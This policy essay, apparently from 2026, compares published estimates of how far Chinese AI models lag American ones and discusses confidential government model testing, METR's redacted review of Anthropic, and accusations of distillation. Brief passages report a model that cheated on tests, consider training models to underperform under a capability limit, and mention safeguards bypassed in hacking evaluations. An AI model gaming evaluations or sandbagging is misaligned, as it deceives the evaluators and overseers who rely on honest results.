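The automatic licence for published weights is difficult to explain as either a safety measure or a way to protect a national asset. A government concerned mainly with safety would be most careful about weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. One concerned mainly with protecting a national asset would not let companies give it to their American competitors for free. Beijing probably still values the customers and influence that open models bring, and may not yet have seen a Chinese model that it considers too dangerous or valuable to publish. Requiring even an automatic licence would let officials block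 such a model later by tightening the conditions.

The restrictions probably reflect both prudence and a wish to protect an asset, but the two motives explain different measures. The travel limits and the Manus decision mainly protect an asset, while DeepSeek's policy and the proposed ban on malicious-code technology are easier to explain as prudence. MiniMax's restrictions fit both motives, since they keep dangerous abilities from the general public but reserve them for institutions in China. Limits on who in China could use a model with such abilities would be stronger evidence of prudence, because export controls leave Chinese users free to misuse it.

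## How Washington estimates Chinese capabilities

Most leading Chinese laboratories still publish their models' weights, so American officials can download the models and test them. They also read company papers, count chips and collect secret intelligence. In 2026, the main published estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed American ones ranged from about three to eight months.

### Testing downloaded models

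CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, has published assessments of several Chinese models. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers. They sent no questions to Z.ai, so the company could not learn what the US government wanted to know. They also tested American models, including Claude Mythos Preview, with some safeguards switched off. Most outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview.

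In April 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it adapted item response theory, a method from psychological testing. This treats each model as a student with a level of ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a level of difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

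1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI used that gap as its estimate of the lag.

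A single score can hide large differences between fields. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of maths problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. But it scored an estimated 32% on CAISI's hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking in more detail. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the long attack, it only equalled Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has few simulated networks, so it treats the second result as weaker evidence.

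Test scores can understate or overstate a model's capabilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't adapt its setup to get the best out of each one, which a determined attacker might do. Cheating can make scores too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests of Z.ai's next model by the security firm Irregular. AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company.

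### Company papers, chips and secret intelligence

Chinese developers publish detailed papers, but they choose which results to include. CAISI found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked level with American models that were about two months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Admitting a lag tends to make a company more believable, but DeepSeek's estimate was still more flattering than CAISI's result.

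Z.ai made a bolder claim, placing GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI, using a software test it had kept private, found the model well below the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai published no benchmark results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards, so outsiders had to test both themselves. It did publish hacking scores for GLM-5.3 in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

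Papers are better evidence of how Chinese engineers work than of how their models compare. Chan cites a DeepSeek design that reduces the computing power and memory a model needs and that Z.ai and other laboratories then adopted. But papers don't show which methods the laboratories have kept secret.

Analysts can also estimate a country's computing power from chip production and imports. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chan told Congress that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000.

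Chip counts can mislead because each Chinese chip is less powerful than a leading American one. Analysts may also miss smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies use abroad. A large advantage in computing power does not guarantee a long lead. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China, yet its best models are only months ahead. Chip counts are a better guide to how many users or automated agents a country could serve at once.

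Of these methods, only secret intelligence could directly reveal a model that a Chinese laboratory has trained but not released, but the public can't check that intelligence. CAISI lists only its own tests and Z.ai's published results as sources for its GLM-5.2 assessment.

### The published estimates

Epoch AI has tracked the gap between open-weight and closed models for several years. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier in hacking ability.

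*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest recent figure for the gap. Raschka calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Models | What the tests covered | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
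| 29 May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| 17 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability and hacking | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| 16 October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The lags in CAISI's July row are the differences between the release date of GLM-5.2 and those of the American models CAISI said it resembled. Epoch AI and Raschka compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but their results are still relevant because the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

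### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different models at different times. A lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model, then drops. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days a month later, though the model had not changed. Moonshot had begun selling access on 23 October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and counting from then would make the lag 52 days. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July but only ninth by mid-September.

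The estimated lag also depends on which capability is tested. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

Chinese and other open-weight models also tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or focused on the kinds of problems in well-known tests. CAISI included two benchmarks whose questions developers could not easily have seen, which helps explain why it estimated such a long lag for V4 Pro.

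Models score about the same on easy tests, even when their capabilities differ. On one mathematics benchmark, CAISI recorded 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 99.5% for Mythos Preview. Analysts who compare models over several years therefore have to keep changing the tests. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of open models into eras and scores each era's models against that era's best result.

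Testers must also decide whether to compare models at equal token counts or equal cost. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but Chinese models cost much less per token. AISI estimated that one full-length simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Those extra attempts would help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

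### What public models reveal about unreleased ones

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between the two countries' private models depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

private gap = public gap + American delay − Chinese delay.

Suppose the public gap is three months. If American laboratories wait three months before release and Chinese laboratories wait one, the private gap is five months. If Chinese laboratories instead wait six months, there is no private gap.

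The delay between internal use and public release can be long at American companies. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public could buy a comparable model, Fable 5. Much less is known about delays at Chinese companies. Those companies can also hold back part of a model, as MiniMax did with M4, so someone who tests the public weights may miss the withheld abilities.

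Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said of China that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Pukar Hamal, the head of the software company SecurityPal AI, responded to such fears by saying that China lacked the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. A chip shortage makes a large secret lead less likely, but it would not stop a laboratory from keeping a strong model secret.

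### GLM-5.2 and the claim that China had matched Mythos

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Prominent people in Silicon Valley praised the Chinese model, and Axios reported that it could match Opus 4.8 at working through tasks on its own. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that month that the American lead was only six to nine months. In an assessment published in July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but only about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

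Later in June, a Wall Street Journal headline said that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, but the article said only that Chinese systems had matched Mythos "in some cybersecurity scenarios". Security researchers told the newspaper that GLM-5.2 was as good as the latest American models at finding software flaws, though it lagged at other tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, accepted that the cautious version was technically true but called the headline false. He argued that many models can recognise a flaw when somebody points them to the right piece of code and gives them enough resources. He thought Mythos was unusual because it could search large amounts of code without such help, then combine several flaws into a working attack. Critics of Aisle's earlier experiment with smaller models had made a similar point.

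CAISI tested both models on two hacking benchmarks and published the scores three weeks or so after the article:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in browser software into an attack | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |

Other tests supported the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one set. In UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

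Mowshowitz was therefore right that GLM-5.2 had not matched Mythos at carrying out attacks. These results don't settle the Journal's narrower claim about finding flaws. ExploitBench gives the model a faulty program together with the patch that repairs it, and the patch is a strong clue to the flaw. Hacking puzzles do require a search, but each one is designed to have a solution.

A decisive test would have given both models the same large, real programs and the same budget, with no hints. The programs would need to contain unpublished flaws, so that neither model could have learned about them in training. Independent reviewers would have counted the real flaws and false alarms over repeated attempts. A second stage could have asked each model to build attacks from the flaws it found.

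Mowshowitz also rejected the Journal's statement that the overall gap had narrowed significantly. He thought GLM-5.2 had reduced the gap for the moment, but that it had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks likewise found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. For hacking, though, AISI's figures support the Journal, since the lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026.

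A different Chinese company came much closer to Mythos that autumn. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests on three new simulated networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that Kimi completed the attack on one of them in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of the same network, where Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed the hardest network, although two OpenAI models had done so.

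Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and had stronger models by December, so the result is consistent with a lag of several months. But a lag is a poor measure of danger, because anyone can now download a model that performs like one Anthropic still restricts. AISI put the cost of each successful attack at about $42.

### Who gains from high and low estimates

Chinese companies attract customers and investors when people believe they have caught up. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by 17 July, when it was also planning to list in Shanghai. Such a company has good reason to publicise its most flattering scores.

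American AI companies can also benefit from high estimates of Chinese capabilities. If China is close behind, a company can argue that strict safety rules or delayed releases would make the United States lose its lead. A company that sells closed models may also want the government to restrict competitors that offer open ones. In August, soon after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate such models.

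On 29 September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). It found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the finding makes its own restrictions look wise, but Epoch AI separately confirmed that the model was good at hacking. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using published fixes that had not yet reached users.

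Both sides of the debate over chip exports can cite either a large gap or a small one as support. Supporters of export controls can present a large gap as proof that the controls work and a small one as a reason to tighten them. Companies that want to sell chips to China can argue that a small gap shows the controls have failed, or that with a large one, more sales would do little harm. Chan took a middle position, telling Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese laboratories but had also pushed China to build up its own chip industry.

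Low estimates of Chinese ability help people who want American companies to slow down, because a large lead leaves time for caution. These estimates may also receive less attention. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that predictions of China inevitably catching up spread widely because they tell a simple story.

Government agencies also have interests, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. CAISI is an American agency that relies on American companies to cooperate voluntarily. However, it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, which made it harder to pick tests that favoured American models. British testers also found, as CAISI did, that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

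## Unreleased American models and confidential government testing

American companies also use models that neither customers nor foreign governments can test. Anthropic described one, identified only as "Model 2", in a risk report on 14 August 2026. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, generating data and running automated tasks. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model and said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell.

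Outsiders could conclude that Anthropic's best internal model was somewhat better than Mythos 5, but couldn't tell by how much. Anthropic wasn't sure either, writing that its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in its models' abilities. Even a spy with the full test results would have had to guess the size of the difference.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access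 to the models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. METR compared how quickly an index combining many benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Method | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
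|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR thought AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

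Some of these qualifications disappeared as the news spread. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning well-specified tasks. A foreign official who read only the summary would overestimate what METR found.

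Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved, and forecasts for future models.

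Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor that knew which improvements in method had contributed most would know where to put its own researchers. But METR could still publish the general fact that AI was probably causing most of the acceleration. General Groves made a similar choice with the Smyth Report, and his critics objected that the general facts were what a rival needed most. Rival laboratories probably learned less from METR than Soviet engineers did from Smyth, because they already used AI to write code.

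METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private evidence supported. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one private indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

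The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its warning threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

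METR was not fully independent of Anthropic. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and one member of the METR team had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which outsiders would struggle to estimate otherwise.

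### The threshold in Anthropic's securities filing

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission describing the risks to investors. One risk concerned the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it could observe or expect the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would have taken two at the earlier rate. The doubling counts only if automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers would not be enough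 by itself, because the policy measures how fast the models improve.

Anthropic changed its position twice in 15 days.

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past. Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. |
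| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. |

A company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors, so a statement in a prospectus is more credible than one in a press release. But lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of, and this risk makes Anthropic's technology look impressive.

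Through disclosures made under American investor protection law, readers in China had an account of Anthropic's internal progress within a day. On 3 November, the Chinese journalist Yang (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, wrote for the technology site DoNews that the new disclosures supported the company's claim to a technical advantage, while warning investors that safety limits might slow its business. Yang also reported that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, even if this became technically possible.

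Neither Chinese readers nor American investors could check the claim made on 10 November. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. Its forecasts were among the evidence METR could not publish.

The news was also easy to miss. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. But an analyst in Beijing who read only the card would have misjudged how fast Anthropic expected its research to progress.

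### The Navier–Stokes episode

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years and carried a prize of $1 million. The model proved that smooth solutions to the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a version of the proof that a computer can check.

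On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions that includes Navier–Stokes. The company wrote that the rumours, along with a "step change" in its internal model's performance, inspired it to set AI agents to work on all the Millennium problems that were still open and a few others. The passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* dates the solution to Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. That puts the launch on Tuesday or early Wednesday, within about a day of staff hearing the rumours.

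The rumours seem to have come from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. The two had spent almost a year on related problems, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They later heard that OpenAI believed Anthropic had solved "a major open problem", and got in touch.

Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt, and complained that it took some time to answer. He also asked whether the model had been trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he said he got no answer about training. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. OpenAI had offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish first,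 or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

This is unusually good evidence of pursuit because OpenAI itself named the rumours as a reason. In most cases, including the Mythos announcement, outsiders can see only that one laboratory made progress after another did. But OpenAI also cited the improvement in its model, so it might have tried the problem soon anyway. It also spent only a few days redirecting an existing model, whereas pursuit in Ding's model means speeding up research in general, which takes much longer and puts safety at greater risk.

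Keeping the breakthrough unpublished did not prevent OpenAI from pursuing it. The rumours only had to suggest that problems of this kind were now within reach, even if they were inaccurate and included none of the mathematics. Hiroshima had similarly proved to Stalin that an atomic bomb was possible. The Soviet Union took four more years to test its own bomb, while OpenAI took only four days because it already had the model and a proof requires no factories.

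### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fell into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company published something on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

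Green and Long's problem is that rivals tend to dismiss a bare claim, while a demonstration may show them how to respond. Mathematics largely avoids this because a reader can check a proof without access to the model, and the proof does not show how OpenAI trained the model. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the argument, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mistakes also became public quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

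The figures for prompts and computing power are also useful to a competitor because they suggest that the results did not depend on months of guidance from expert mathematicians. Another laboratory with a strong enough model could therefore hope to do the same. But OpenAI chose the subject, and the manuscripts don't directly show whether the model can break into computer networks or design better AI, which a foreign government would care about more. They also don't show how close the model came to solving the problems that produced no paper.

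Some mathematicians objected to any use of a private model. A week earlier, an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI laboratories to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. The group warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". In April, Chinese entrepreneurs had expressed a similar fear that they would lose access to the best American models. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly.

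### A proposal to measure models by perplexity

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure.

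Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it gave each a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2.

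Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at a task such as programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a perplexity limit would do little to restrain it.

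A capability limit would give companies a reason to cheat on benchmarks to look less capable, whereas they usually cheat to look more capable. A developer could train its model to predict ordinary text badly while leaving its useful skills intact, and report that the model was safely within the limit.

Companies that want to protect their methods can report perplexity without describing a model's design or training data. Anthropic released its figures within days, a month after redacting most of METR's best evidence, which suggests that it considered the figures much less sensitive. But a competitor could not confirm the figure for an unreleased model unless someone it trusted ran the test. If American and Chinese laboratories adopted such a limit, they would have to agree on who would run the test.

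### The June order and the 30-day request

In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to switch off both models three days after releasing them. The government has also asked companies to submit models before release.

Fable 5's buyers lost access to it for 19 days, and security teams that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access to that model too. The order covered models Anthropic had already released. An export control limits who may receive a technology, but does not by itself give officials information about what else a company is developing. American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so a lack of government access to the model did not cause the episode.

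By August, the government was asking for earlier notice. Semafor reported that it wanted frontier laboratories to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The White House said it had discussed a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not plan to publish the details. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would apply only to the top products of American developers and would exempt cheaper AI software. Without the details, outsiders can't confirm that scope, or tell which tests officials run, what result would worry them or what they would do about it.

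The 30 days are counted back from a release, so the request covers only models that a company plans to release. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. If the framework had applied to the announcement on 7 April, officials would have received the model by 8 March, less than two weeks after the staff did. The framework would not have covered Model 2, because Anthropic did not plan to release it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* had warned a year earlier that policymakers knew little about models in internal use, and a request tied to release leaves much of that problem unsolved.

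### The case for keeping the tests confidential

Early access gives the government time to repair its own systems and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals before anyone can buy a model that could be used to attack them. The government may also want to use the model for offence. Semafor's commentary argues that the framework's main purpose is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for both offensive and defensive cyber operations that officials would want to keep private anyway. Knowledge of flaws in a rival's network is the kind of capability that Green and Long expect a state to hide.

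Companies also need confidentiality to cooperate. A developer that hands over a model a month early does not want competitors to learn what the model can do, or how, in the meantime. Ding's model supports confidentiality, because in it a confidential warning provokes much less pursuit than a public one, as long as nobody leaks it. The Navier–Stokes rumours show how hard it is to prevent leaks. Each additional official who tests a model could leak information, and a competitor may need very little of it to respond.

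Secrecy can also make the tests more accurate, as it does for private benchmarks. A company that knew which hacking tasks the government would set could prepare its model for them or train it to fail them.

### The case against

Safety advocates object that outsiders cannot tell whether the tests are any good. The government does not use secret methods to approve medicines or judge whether cars are safe. If officials missed a serious danger, or let a model through because its developer had influence in Washington, the public might never learn of it. METR's experience suggests this worry is reasonable. Anthropic's public statement about its pace of research was technically accurate, but the private evidence gave a noticeably different impression, and the public found out only because an outside group had seen both.

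Semafor argues that the government's secrecy hides little more than an immature science of testing, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. This may be correct, but it reassures Americans more than it reassures a foreign government. Officials in Beijing can't tell whether the testing framework is empty or gives American hackers a month of exclusive access to every new model. They reportedly already feared that the United States would use Mythos against China. During the missile gap, the US Air Force made high estimates of Soviet forces where it lacked information, and Chinese military planners have similar reasons to assume the worst.

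Officials have good reason to hide the framework's test questions, the flaws a model finds and anything about how a company trained the model. It is harder to see what a rival would gain from knowing which agency runs the tests, which models qualify or how a company can appeal. The government could also adopt the arrangement METR had with Anthropic, under which an outside reviewer sees the private evidence and can tell the public whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

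A published rule on what American agencies may do with a model during the 30 days would be more difficult. Chinese officials could not verify an American promise to use early access only for defence. They might believe a promise to report every flaw in widely used software to its maintainers, because they could look for the repairs. But American agencies would then give up flaws they could have exploited.

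### What the bills in Congress would change

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A statutory process would replace the request to which companies now respond, though officials could still keep many evaluation results confidential.

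Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like the 30-day request, it would not automatically let officials see a model that its developer keeps for internal use. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see a model like Model 2 while staff were using it, and notice a change in the pace of research before a prospectus disclosed it. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators would need much the same evidence for this that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and companies would have to trust the government to keep it from competitors and foreign spies. Most of the draft's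 measures would take 18 months to start. SB 53, California's reporting law for internal models, would still apply in the meantime, since none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

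## Public accusations of model copying and theft

A company that keeps a model to itself gives its competitors almost nothing to copy. Once it sells access, any customer can save the model's answers and train another model on them. The seller can't prevent this completely, because the answers are what customers pay for. In 2026 American laboratories and officials accused Chinese developers of copying models this way on a very large scale, which revealed part of how the accusers monitor for copying.

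### What distillation can transfer

Helen Toner, who runs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, called this technique, distillation, "not inherently nefarious" in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* on 22 April 2026 (Toner, 2026). Google uses it to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own Gemini models, and academics often use it on commercial models for research.

A developer that uses distillation can shorten or skip some of the steps in training a model, but unlike someone who steals a model's weights, it still has to train its own model with its own chips and engineers. Toner saw strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but thought it was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that they stay close behind American laboratories.

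### The American accusations

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for about four-fifths. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

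The same month, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee that it had evidence that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models, "including through new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026). Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. All three companies regarded the activity as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation.

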